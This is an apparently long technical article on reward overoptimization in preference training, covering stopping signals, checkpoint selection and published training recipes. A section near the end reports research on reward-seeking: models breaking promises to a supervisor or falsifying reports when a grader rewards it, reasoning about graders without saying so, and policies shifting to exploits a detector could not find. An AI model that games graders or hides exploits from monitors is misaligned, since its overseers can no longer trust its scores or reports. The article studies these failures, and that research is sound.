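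They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with reward models of 0.8 to 2.7 billion parameters, using an 8-billion-parameter gold model. Gold scores kept rising with BSPO but fell with most of the alternatives, including ensembles of four reward models. BSPO also remained effective when they reversed 15% of the labels. The GPT-4o comparison with the starting model, described earlier for PPO, also included an ensemble and BSPO.

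| Method | Win rate at step 79 | Win rate at step 158 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, one reward model | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| PPO, minimum of an ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

BSPO was still improving after the number of steps had doubled, and it never fell below the starting model. That is a good sign, but its retained gain can't be calculated without a peak, and a longer run might still have declined. The probability threshold was easy to set because results were similar from 0.000001 to 0.0001, though improvement was slower outside that range. The exact penalty value hardly mattered. BSPO requires no extra labels, and Dai and colleagues describe its additional memory and computation as negligible.

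With exact value estimates, BSPO provably improves the policy at every update until it is the best one, according to the proxy reward, that uses only supported tokens. This guarantee protects against reward errors outside the preference data but not within it. If labelers consistently preferred flattering answers, BSPO would still learn to flatter. It could also perform poorly on prompts unlike those in the preference data, where there may be no supported response to choose. BSPO works by changing the critic, so developers who use GRPO, which has no critic, would need a different way to apply it.

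## Signals for stopping when the true reward is not measured

BSPO, ensembles and fresh labels can delay the decline in true reward, but the developer still has to decide when to stop training. When the true reward is not measured, the developer needs a signal that is easy to log and that changes near the true reward's peak. The proxy reward and the loss, which training code logs by default, are the worst indicators of that peak. Better signals compare the policy's responses with something that training has not optimized, but each misses some kinds of decline.

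### Rewards and losses

The proxy reward can't be used to identify when the true reward peaks, because overoptimization is by definition the period in which the proxy still rises while the true reward falls. Stopping when the proxy levels off doesn't help much either, since the plateau may come long after the decline begins.

Direct preference losses have a similar measure, implicit-reward accuracy, which is the share of preference pairs in which training has raised the preferred response's log-ratio above the rejected one's. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between this accuracy and win rate for DPO and SLiC. The correlation was weakly positive for IPO, but only because larger models both fitted the pairs better and wrote better summaries. Among IPO models of the same size, accuracy did not predict win rate. The loss was no better a predictor, although in pretraining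 and instruction tuning a lower loss usually means a better model.

Stopping at the lowest validation loss is the standard rule in supervised learning. Barla and colleagues tested it on DPO runs with three models, using held-out pairs from UltraFeedback. Higher losses tended to go with better win rates, and the checkpoint with the lowest loss did not have the highest win rate.

Held-out DPO loss can rise because the policy becomes too confident about the pairs it ranks incorrectly. Suppose a policy ranks 70% of held-out pairs correctly, and the margin $\beta\Delta$ is $u$ for those pairs and $-u$ for the rest. The average loss is lowest at $u = \ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$, where it equals 0.61. If training increases $u$ to 3, the loss rises to 0.95, above the untrained policy's 0.69, although the policy still ranks the same 70% correctly. The policy's new responses may still be improving while this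 loss rises.

Comparing DPO losses between runs with different β is even less reliable. As Kruzhilov points out, the loss depends only on the product of β and the margin Δ. A margin of 10 with a β of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.31, and so does a margin of 100 with a β of 0.01. With a β of 0.001, a margin of 50 lowers the loss only from 0.693 to 0.668, so the curve looks almost flat while the policy changes a great deal. Logging the margin avoids this problem, but the margin only measures how far the policy has moved on stored pairs and doesn't measure how good its responses are.

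### Distance, length and variety

A KL threshold is the simplest signal based on the policy's own responses. The developer estimates the KL from sampled responses and stops when it passes the threshold. PPO code often computes this estimate already, while DPO requires extra sampling. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (Gao et al.) provides the main evidence for this approach. It found that two policies of different sizes, trained against the same reward model, reached their highest true reward at almost the same KL. But the right threshold varies widely between projects, so the developer has to take it from an earlier run that measured quality and used the same algorithm and a similar reward model.

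Some exploits barely affect KL. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the example of a policy that adopts a sycophantic tone, and it concludes that tracking outputs alone is not enough to detect such changes. Suppose the reference model opens with a compliment 5% of the time, and the policy always does but is otherwise unchanged. Its KL is $\ln 20$, or about 3 nats, well below the 10 to 24 nats at which the PPO policies of Sun and colleagues did best. A KL threshold is therefore better at detecting general drift than at detecting a single exploit.

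Average response length is easy to log, and a sharp rise is a reason to read some responses. But length doesn't show when the true reward peaks. Rafailov and colleagues cite earlier work in which DPO models' responses kept getting longer throughout training, even after their win rates stopped improving. Steady length doesn't show that training is going well either, since the length penalty that Rafailov and colleagues tried didn't prevent performance from declining.

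Repeated phrases and responses that run into the length limit are clearer signs of trouble, but they tend to appear after the policy is already broken. Entropy, which measures how varied the policy's responses are, is harder to interpret. If a model chooses evenly among 100 answers and training narrows the choice to 10, entropy falls from 4.6 to 2.3 nats whether those 10 are the best answers or the worst. Successful training normally lowers entropy, so a developer can't use a particular value as a signal to stop.

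### Reward models and judges outside the training loop

A second reward model, trained on separate labels and never used as the optimization target, gives a more direct check, as in the split-data test by Bai and colleagues. Training should stop when this model's score for new responses stops rising. Under the logarithmic rule from Aouad and colleagues, setting aside half of a set of 30,000 comparisons reduces the largest possible gain by only about 3%.

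Errors that the two models share delay the alarm. Suppose the true gain at $k$ times the peak distance is proportional to $2k - k^2$, the quadratic curve that fitted the direct losses about as well as Gao and colleagues' formula. The training reward model misses the harm entirely and gives a score of $2k$. The second model misses a share $s$ of the harm, so its score is

$$2k - (1-s)\,k^2, \qquad \text{which peaks at } k = \frac{1}{1-s}$$

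| Share of the harm the second model misses | Distance at which its score peaks | True gain retained there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 10% | 1.11 | 99% |
| 25% | 1.33 | 89% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0% |

A second reward model that shares a few of the first one's errors is almost as good as the true reward for deciding when to stop, but one that shares half of them gives no warning until the whole gain from training is gone. The share is unknown in practice, though using a different pretrained model and different labelers for the second reward model should reduce it.

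A developer who trains several reward models can also log how much they disagree about the policy's responses. Disagreement should grow as the responses become less like the models' training data, though it can't reveal an error that all the models share. Disagreement can also rise when nothing is wrong. In the PEPO experiments, exact sampling eventually rejected almost every draw as the adapters diverged, although win rates with the token-level version didn't decline. A less strict sampling rule still accepted about 80% of draws, so how alarming disagreement looks can depend on how the developer measures it.

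A developer can use a language-model judge to compare each checkpoint's responses with the reference model's, and stop training when the win rate falls. Most over-training curves for direct losses come from judges like this. Monitoring response quality during DPO training often seems practical, although Barla and colleagues argue that developers can't do it and that early stopping therefore isn't an option. In their own experiments, answering 805 prompts with an 8-billion-parameter model and judging the answers took about half an hour on one GPU, while an epoch of ordinary training took 3.6 hours. With that many prompts, the win rate has a standard error of up to 1.8 percentage points.

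The judge should be a different model from any that supplies rewards or labels. It can still share those models' preferences, for example for long answers, and the table above applies to it too. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also found that win rates judged by GPT-4 depend on the structure of the prompt, so a developer should keep the judge and its prompt the same throughout a run.

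### Outliers and gradients

Miao and colleagues look for overoptimization in a reward model's internal representation of responses. Their reward model, InfoRM, has an encoder that converts a prompt and response, $x$, into a short vector $s$, from which a small network computes the reward. Training maximizes the usual preference term minus a cost for the information in the vectors:

$$\log\sigma(r_w - r_l) - \beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(s\mid x_w)\,\|\,q(s)) + \mathrm{KL}(p(s\mid x_l)\,\|\,q(s))\big]$$

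Here $q$ is a fixed normal distribution, and β is separate from the penalty coefficient in RLHF. The penalty on the encoder pushes it to drop features that don't help predict preferences. In the resulting space, responses that exploit the reward tend to lie far from those of the supervised model.

The Cluster Separation Index (CSI) measures this separation:

1. Generate responses with the current policy and with the supervised model, and encode them all with InfoRM.
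2. Group the policy's vectors into clusters $C_i$ with DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds the number of clusters itself, and compute the center of each cluster.
3. Find the distance $d_i$ from each center to the nearest response of the supervised model.
4. Multiply each distance by the number of responses in the cluster, and add up the results:

$$\mathrm{CSI} = \sum_i |C_i|\, d_i$$

If 100 responses form one cluster at a distance of 0.2, the index is 100 × 0.2 = 20. If 10 of them then move to a separate cluster at a distance of 5, the index rises to 90 × 0.2 + 10 × 5 = 68.

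The stopping rule compares the latest change in the index with the average of all earlier changes. If the latest change is more than ten times that average, training stops and the developer keeps the model from before the jump. In the example, if earlier changes averaged 2, the jump of 48 would be 24 times the average, so training would stop. But if the index rose by 5 at every evaluation, the ratio would stay at 1 and the rule would never stop training, however far the responses had moved. A developer would also need a limit on the index itself.

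In a 7-billion-parameter policy trained on an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. Miao and colleagues found that outliers appeared at the same time as such jumps on 16 datasets. GPT-4 judged most of the outliers to be overoptimized, based on instructions that described excessive caution, answers that missed the user's intent, and meaningless repetition. The index therefore detects fairly obvious failures, but it might miss flattery, since a flattering answer might not be an outlier. It's also unclear whether the jump comes near the peak of a gold reward, because the researchers didn't compare their timing.

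The index also depends on InfoRM's representation, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's representation were not reliably bad responses. A developer can still train the policy on another reward model and use InfoRM only as a monitor, as in this run. The index lags somewhat and requires generating responses to test prompts.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced the clusters with a statistical test. If the supervised model's vectors have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a response's Mahalanobis distance is

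$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)}$$

The test measures how far a response's vector is from the mean of the supervised responses, in units of the normal variation in each direction. It marks the response as an outlier if fewer than 1% of supervised responses would be that far away, assuming the vectors are normally distributed. The developer logs the share of outliers, which is easier to interpret than the CSI because it has a natural baseline of about 1%. In tests with four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 considered exploitative had much larger distances than normal ones. The researchers suggest using the share for early stopping, but the GPT-4 labels have the same limitation as before.

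The size of the policy's gradient may also be a warning sign. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found that the reward model tends to be more accurate where this gradient is small. They steered the policy toward regions with small gradients during training and got higher judged win rates than with a KL penalty. A practitioner could instead log the gradient's size and treat a lasting rise as a reason to check quality. However, gradient size also depends on the batch size, the scale of the rewards and, in DPO, β, so a threshold from one run may not suit another.

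### Stopping after repeated declines

Stopping on a noisy signal requires a decision rule. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses one of the simplest, which is to evaluate the model at regular intervals and stop training after $k$ score declines in a row. It keeps the checkpoint with the best evaluation score. EvalStop runs in the scheduler of a shared computing cluster, so stopping one run frees its GPUs for others.

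EvalStop has been tested only in a simulator. In the main test, 80% of the 200 jobs were RLHF runs. About 60% of those overoptimized, with scores that peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then fell. The rest kept improving, apart from noise. With $k = 2$ and an evaluation after every 15% of training, EvalStop caught 99.3% of the overoptimizing runs, and 98.3% of its stops were correct. It reduced the share of computation spent after a peak from 34.5% to 26.9%. A rule that stopped when the training loss leveled off caught only 38.3% of the overoptimizing runs.

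Zhang and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, but judging by their figures, this also counts other kinds of jobs. Among healthy RLHF runs alone, the rate works out to about 2.3%. EvalStop is also less accurate when evaluations are noisier. When the standard deviation of the noise was 0.05, it caught 89% of overoptimizing runs and 91% of its stops were correct. At 0.12, these figures fell to 70% and 81%.

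The rule suits the simulated curves unusually well, because healthy runs produce a steady rise and bad runs a single clear peak. The researchers say the main missing test is to replay the rule on records of real training runs.

A larger $k$, often called patience, reduces false alarms but increases overshoot. If quality is flat and each score has independent noise, any $k+1$ consecutive scores are equally likely to come in any order, and only one of the $(k+1)!$ orders is strictly decreasing. The second column below gives the chance of at least one such decline in 20 evaluations. The last two columns describe a noiseless run that peaks at step 1,000 and is evaluated every 100 steps. They use Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning and assume that distance grows in proportion to steps.

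| Patience $k$ | Chance of a false stop in 20 evaluations | Step at which training stops | Retained gain of the last model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nearly 100% | 1,100 | 0.995 |
| 2 | 96% | 1,200 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 47% | 1,300 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 11% | 1,400 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 2% | 1,500 | 0.89 |

A patience of 2 worked in the simulator because healthy runs kept improving and had only about six evaluations each. On a long plateau, it would almost certainly stop the run. Stopping there does little harm if the model has finished improving, but it loses further gains if quality is still rising too slowly to detect through the noise.

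A developer who saves checkpoints can go back to an earlier model, so training too long mostly wastes computation. Stopping on a false signal can mean missing a better model that the run would have reached later. A patience of 3 or 4 is therefore safer than 1 or 2 when there is computation to spare.

Noise also delays correct stops, because one lucky score resets the count. If training raises the win rate by 20 points at its peak, the formula implies a fall of only about 0.4 points over the next 200 steps, which is far too small to detect with 805 prompts. Comparing averages of several neighboring scores would help, and Zhang and colleagues mention more elaborate statistical methods for detecting a change.

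The right patience also depends on the interval between evaluations. In the simulator, a patience of 4 stopped only 2 of the 200 jobs, because a run that peaked at 60% of its length had too few evaluations left for four declines. With a patience of 2, evaluating every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computation, while evaluating every 30% saved less than 1%.

### Stopping before a decline is possible

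A developer who knows an upper bound on how wrong the proxy is, measured as the angle θ between the proxy reward and the true reward, could stop training before the true reward can fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) proves that this is possible for reinforcement learning in general.

The idea is easiest to see with one prompt and a few possible responses. Write each reward function as a list with one number per response, and subtract its average. A training step changes the list of response probabilities, and the expected reward rises if this change points less than 90° away from the reward list. Let φ be the angle between the change and the proxy reward. A true reward within θ of the proxy can fall only if φ + θ is more than 90°, so it is safe to continue while

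$$\cos\varphi \;\ge\; \sin\theta$$

The developer divides the rise in proxy reward by the largest rise that a policy change of the same size could achieve, and stops training when this ratio is too small.

Suppose the proxy gives responses A, B and C rewards of 10, 8 and 0, and the policy starts by choosing each equally often. If training follows the proxy as directly as possible, it first removes C, which leaves A with 56% and B with 44%. After that, it can only move probability from B to A, and cos φ for this move is 0.19. If θ could be as large as 20°, sin θ is 0.34. Since cos φ is smaller than sin θ, training should stop as soon as C is gone.

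Stopping early helps if the true rewards are 8, 9 and 0, which are about 17° from the proxy. The policy then earns 8.4 on average, but would earn only 8 if training continued until it always chose A. If the proxy is correct, stopping early earns 9.1 instead of 10. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* gives an upper limit on this kind of loss, and shows that in some cases the stopping point is the best possible against the worst true reward within the angle.

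The rule is hard to apply to a language model because nobody can list all the possible responses, and the angle depends on rewards for gibberish as much as for plausible answers. Preference labels can't bound the angle either, because they don't cover most responses. Replacing the size of the change with the distance $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ doesn't solve the problem. For policies that are exact solutions of the RLHF objective with normally distributed rewards, the proxy reward rises in proportion to $d$, so the ratio never falls and the rule would never stop the run.

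### Why a signal weakens when people rely on it

A monitoring signal is most useful when training can't improve it without improving quality. Once the signal is added to the reward, training can improve it even if quality doesn't improve. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports that, in experiments with a flawed reward, penalizing the exploits a detector could find led policies to use the ones it couldn't. The detector's alarm rate would have fallen while exploitation continued.

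The outlier test raises the same concern. The 2025 paper by Miao and colleagues also uses the Mahalanobis distance as a penalty during training. The penalty improved judged quality, but it directly trains the policy to avoid outliers. A low share of outliers is then weaker evidence that the policy is good, so a run that uses the penalty needs a different monitor.

A signal used only to decide when to stop is under much less pressure, because the policy receives no gradient from it. But *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that early-stopping metrics are also vulnerable. Choosing the best-scoring checkpoint is a form of best-of-n selection. With 20 checkpoints, it applies at most about 2 nats of selection. If the developer also tries 10 combinations of β and learning rate, the limit rises to 4.3 nats for the resulting 200 candidates.

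Half of the winner's apparent lead may be error, as in the earlier example of a proxy with normally distributed noise. Running more experiments raises the top score but doesn't change that proportion. A developer can protect against this by keeping one judge or set of labels out of all these decisions and using it only on the final candidates.

### Reward-seeking that quality scores can miss

A model's scores can stay high while the reasons for its behavior change. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies reward-seeking, where a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that follows the developers' intentions, so an ordinary quality score can't distinguish them.

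To separate the two, the researchers changed the model's beliefs by training one copy on synthetic documents in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another, and a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. They measured how much more often each style appeared in the copy trained to believe that the grader preferred it. In other versions of the experiment, the grader's preference conflicted with that of OpenAI's leadership or with fictional EU law.

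This test was applied to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend was strong on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

The difference was larger in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then complete its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise, depending on what the documents said.

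| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

If an evaluation made it obvious that honesty scored well, the late checkpoint could look more honest than the early one. A developer who used that evaluation to choose when to stop would then keep the late checkpoint, even though its honesty depended more on the grader. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report. But o3's training run differs from preference training with a learned reward model, so these results don't show how quickly reward-seeking would grow in that kind of training.

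The method takes too much compute for routine monitoring, since the coding-style tests alone required 36 fine-tuned models for each checkpoint. Reading a model's internal activations may be more practical. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports that activations often reveal reward hacking while the visible text still looks harmless. Højmark and colleagues also describe work by Anthropic in which a monitor detected signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training.

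A developer could run such a monitor on every checkpoint, but reward-seeking may start to grow while response quality is still improving. Stopping at the first sign of reward-seeking could then give up some of the gain from preference training.

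## Choosing a checkpoint with few trusted labels

A developer who saves checkpoints can choose the stopping point after the run ends. Automatic monitors can rule out parts of the run, but the final choice requires trusted labels, usually from people, and most projects can afford only a few thousand labels. With so few, a developer can easily miss a real difference between two checkpoints or mistake a lucky score for a better model.

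### How many labels a comparison needs

Suppose people compare a checkpoint's answers with the reference model's, giving one label for each of $n$ prompts. If the two models are equally good, the measured win rate varies around 50% with a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt n$. The usual test reports a difference when the measured rate is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%, which happens by chance 5% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of $p$, the test needs

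$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

| True win rate | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 190 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 53% | 2,180 |
| 52% | 4,900 |

With the 2,500 comparisons mentioned earlier, a 52% win rate is two standard errors above 50%. But a test with that many labels would miss a true win rate of 52% about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires nearly twice as many labels.

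Labelers' mistakes further increase the number of labels needed. If labelers pick the worse answer 20% of the time, a true win rate of 55% looks like 53%, and the number needed rises from 780 to 2,180. A second label on the same pair of answers adds less information than a label on a new prompt, so it is usually better to label more prompts.

Choosing between two checkpoints takes fewer labels if you compare them directly than if you compare each with the reference model. Suppose one beats the reference 65% of the time and the other 60%. Telling those rates apart takes about 1,470 labels per checkpoint, or about 2,900 in all. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the better checkpoint would beat the other 55.3% of the time, which a direct comparison can detect with about 690 labels.

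### Why the winning score is too high

Picking the checkpoint with the highest score introduces another error, because that score tends to be too high. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and each gets 500 labels. Each measured win rate has a standard error of 2.2 points, and the highest of ten independent normal errors averages 1.54 standard errors above zero. The selected checkpoint therefore looks about 3.4 points better than it is on average, even if every label is correct.

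With a fixed number of labels, testing more checkpoints makes this worse because it gives more chances for a lucky score and leaves fewer labels for scoring each checkpoint. In the table, 5,000 labels are divided among equally good checkpoints.

| Checkpoints | Labels for each | Average overstatement of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 0.6 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1.8 points |
| 10 | 500 | 3.4 points |
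| 20 | 250 | 5.9 points |

When the checkpoints differ in quality, the highest score overstates quality less, and the checkpoint with that score is usually one of the better ones. But error in the scores can still make a plateau look like a peak followed by a decline. If ten checkpoints were equally good, the highest score would come before the last checkpoint nine times out of ten.

This makes some published evidence of over-training weaker than it looks. *Budget Internalization* (2026), a study of reasoning models trained under limits on response length, reports both the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy and the final one for 18 runs. They were the same in only three runs. Noise alone would usually favor some earlier checkpoint, so this doesn't show that the other 15 runs declined. Reporting both was still useful because it showed that the study's main conclusions held for either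 choice in every run.

### Getting more from the same labels

If a penalty or a falling learning rate makes the policy change more slowly, the last several checkpoints saved at equal step intervals may be nearly identical, and labeling all of them wastes money. Measuring KL from the reference model requires no labels, so a developer can measure it for every checkpoint and then label a few that are roughly evenly spaced in $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. One late checkpoint is worth including even if its KL has barely changed, because a policy can change while its KL stays constant.

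A second reward model can help a developer decide which checkpoints to label. Lambert's *Over Optimization* reports that in the split-data experiment by Bai and colleagues, gains on the training reward model stopped carrying over to the other reward model after about 150,000 training samples. A developer who found a similar point could concentrate labels on checkpoints before and around it.

The labels also go further if the developer fits one smooth curve through all the scores instead of treating each checkpoint separately. A simple choice is

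$$\text{win rate} = 50\% + d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

which starts at 50%, as it must, and has only two coefficients to estimate. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, fitted the same shape to best-of-n results, once for the gold reward and once for the proxy, and used the area between the curves to compare reward models. A developer could fit it to human labels in the same way.

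Suppose the true win rate follows this curve and peaks at 60% at a distance of 5, and people give 500 labels to each of ten checkpoints at distances from 1 to 10. Picking the checkpoint with the highest raw score gives a model whose true win rate averages 59.3% but whose measured win rate averages 62%. The fitted curve would usually place the peak within 0.2 of the right distance and estimate the peak win rate with a standard error of about one point and almost no upward bias. Using the curve to choose the checkpoint therefore raises the true win rate by less than a point here, and the larger benefit is a realistic estimate of that win rate.

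The curve helps only if quality changes smoothly. If the policy suddenly learns an exploit, a parabola will smooth over the drop and may put the peak in the wrong place. With 500 labels, a score more than about 7 points (three standard errors) from the curve is a reason to read that checkpoint's answers and stop relying on the fit.

The final choice still needs to be confirmed on the separate set of labels recommended earlier, and about 780 would be enough to confirm a 55% win rate over the reference model. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) follows this procedure outside preference training. It used 150 development examples to choose step 100 from six checkpoints, including the starting model, and 945 other examples only to report the final result. If a developer rejects a checkpoint because of its confirmation result, those labels have been used for selection,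 and the next choice needs new labels to confirm it.

### Stopping before any labels arrive

Sometimes the developer must choose a stopping point with no labels. Suppose earlier projects suggest that the peak is equally likely to be at step 500, 1,000 or 2,000. The table shows the average retained gain for several stopping points. The middle column uses the formula derived earlier, $k(1-\ln k)$, where $k$ is the stopping point as a multiple of the peak. The last column uses the quadratic alternative, $k(2-k)$, which fitted the results for direct preference losses about as well.

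| Stop at step | $k(1-\ln k)$ | $k(2-k)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| 750 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| 2,000 | 0.02 | −2.33 |

For example, if the run stops at step 750, $k$ is 1.5, 0.75 or 0.375 in the three cases, and the first formula gives retained gains of 0.89, 0.97 and 0.74, for an average of 0.87. The average is highest when the run stops at about step 740 under the first formula and step 670 under the second. Both are well before the middle guess of 1,000 and the average guess of 1,167. As in the earlier example with two possible peaks, uncertainty about the peak is a reason to stop early. Someone who cares most about the worst of the three cases should stop a little later, at about step 860, which keeps at least 79% of the gain in every case under the first formula.

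These figures assume that the peak is equally high wherever it occurs and that distance grows in proportion to steps. If late peaks tend to be higher, as they were for larger reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the best stopping point moves later. The averages for step 2,000 are also unreliable, because they depend on the formulas' predictions at four times the peak distance, where both predict a model far worse than the reference.

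If the developer can train for all 2,000 steps, 1,000 labels would usually be enough to pick the right checkpoint. With the first 500 labels, people compare the checkpoints from steps 500 and 1,000. If the earlier one wins, the developer keeps it. Otherwise, people use the other 500 labels to compare steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the developer keeps the winner. If the peak win rate is 70% and win rates follow the Bradley-Terry formula, this procedure picks the right checkpoint about 96% of the time. It retains about 99% of the peak gain on average, compared with 87% for the best blind choice.

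The 1,000 labels are enough because the worst mistakes are also the easiest to detect. When the peak is at step 500, that checkpoint beats the one from step 1,000 about 59% of the time. Choosing between steps 950 and 1,000 might take tens of thousands of labels, but a developer would gain almost nothing from picking the better one.

### What a perfect stop was worth

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI measured the value of stopping at exactly the right point. They trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, to imitate people supervising systems more capable than themselves. They reported the performance gap recovered, which is the strong model's improvement over its weak supervisor as a share of the improvement it would get from training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, and the strong model scores 65% when trained on weak labels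 and 80% when trained on correct ones, it has recovered 25% of the gap.

When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell well before the end of the first pass through the data, as it learned to copy the supervisor's errors. Accuracy typically kept rising when the two were closer in ability. The researchers then "cheated" by using the correct labels to pick when to stop.

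For reward models trained on ChatGPT comparison data, the perfect stop recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. On a set of language tasks, it recovered 15 points more than training to the end and 10 points more than stopping when accuracy on the weak labels peaked. Stopping at that peak therefore seems to have given only about a third of the possible benefit. Burns and colleagues note that noise may slightly inflate the best accuracies, which is the selection error described above.

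The value of a perfect stop also depended on the training loss. Adding a term that reinforced the student's confident predictions, even when they contradicted the weak label, made the loss more robust and provided much of the benefit of better stopping. For large gaps in ability, it cut the advantage of a perfect stop over a stop based on weak labels from 15 points to about 5.

These results come from classifiers and reward models, not policies that generate text, so the percentages don't carry over to DPO or RLHF. Later theoretical papers differ on how essential early stopping is when training on weak labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) warns against excessive training, while *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) finds that a strong model trained on limited data can outperform its supervisor without early stopping.

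### How developers choose epochs and β

Some of the most detailed public recipes come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which releases its models' data and code. For the models described in *Olmo 3* (2025), it ran DPO for one epoch and tuned both the learning rate and the size of the preference dataset. The data were mostly synthetic. In many pairs, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one.

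Ai2 found that the best amount of data depended on the task. Scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, then leveled off or fell. Scores on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition were still rising when the other two began to fall. The choice of stopping point therefore depended on how much Ai2 valued each ability.

Tuning the dataset size is a form of early stopping, but it isn't quite the same as keeping an early checkpoint from a long run. If the learning rate falls to zero by the end of each run, a model trained on 75,000 pairs has finished its schedule, while a checkpoint from the same point in a longer run was saved when training was still taking large steps. A developer who finds a peak in one long run could check whether a run that ends there does better.

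*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which studies the same kind of synthetic pairs, describes a broader search over four learning rates, two values of β and four dataset sizes. Training on part of the data usually gave slightly better results than training on all 264,806 pairs. The paper then trained the best configuration with five random seeds and kept the best run, a practice it attributes to Ai2's earlier Tülu 3 models. Some of that run's advantage may be real, and the released model keeps it, but someone who repeats the recipe with one new seed should expect a lower score.

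Published values of β are hard to compare. The search above covered β values of 5 and 10, whereas a DPO guide from Thinking Machines uses 0.1 in its example. The larger values are for a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the length of the response. For two 200-token answers, a β of 5 in that version is equivalent to 0.025 in the ordinary loss, so it constrains the policy to the reference model less than the guide's 0.1 does.

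Values also vary between models in the same family. For reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports a β of 0.05 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.1 for the 32-billion model, and both 0.03 and 0.1, at different stages, for the 13-billion model. The OLMo 2 models also needed much higher learning rates in supervised training and DPO than Ai2's recipe for Llama 3.1 used. These differences suggest searching around a published setting rather than adopting it unchanged.

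### How developers choose the final checkpoint

For the reinforcement learning stage of Tülu 3, Ai2 evaluated the 8-billion-parameter model every 100 steps and the 70-billion-parameter model every 40. It chose the final 8-billion model by its scores on mathematics and instruction following. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that the released models of all three sizes, up to 405 billion parameters, were checkpoints from before the end of their runs. For the reason given above, three such checkpoints are weak evidence that scores declined later in training. Ai2's comparison across values of β is better evidence, because policies that moved further from the starting model usually had lower average scores.

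Some 8-billion-parameter runs reached 89.4% on grade-school mathematics and 84.8% on instruction following, compared with 87.6% and 82.4% for the released model. Ai2 passed them over because they tended to do worse on other tests.

For Olmo 3, Ai2 chose checkpoints using people's impressions as well as scores. Staff asked candidate models a set of informal questions, which they called a vibe test, and also considered response length. They took two DPO models into reinforcement learning, the one with the best average score and one that scored slightly lower but did better in the vibe test. They then ranked the resulting checkpoints by average score and used length and another vibe test to make the final choice. Lambert, who worked on these models, reports that Ai2 released a checkpoint that was better at mathematics, code and reasoning rather than those that chat judges scored highest.

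Ai2 also measured how much its benchmark scores varied between repeated evaluations of the same model. The standard deviation was 1.24 points on AlpacaEval and 0.22 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. With ten equally good checkpoints, the highest score would be too high by about 1.9 points on AlpacaEval but only 0.3 on MMLU. Evaluation took 10% to 20% of the computing budget while Ai2 was developing the recipe, so repeating every test many times would have used a lot of compute.

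Ai2 later extended the reinforcement learning run of its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from 750 steps to 2,300. Ai2 stopped there for lack of computing power, while performance was still improving overall. The score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6 at step 750 to 68.1 at step 2,300. But the best checkpoint on AlpacaEval, a measure of chat quality, was the one from the end of DPO, before reinforcement learning began. It scored 78.6, compared with 74.2 at step 750 and 69.1 at step 2,300.

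Other developers try to avoid depending on a single checkpoint. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes saving 16 checkpoints 100 steps apart and testing many weighted averages of them. Testing so many combinations on the same benchmarks makes it more likely that the best one scored highest by chance. *Command A* (2025) reports that Cohere alternated between two training methods in the final stage because the next phase was likely to correct any regression from the last one. That claim rests on Cohere's observations during its own training.

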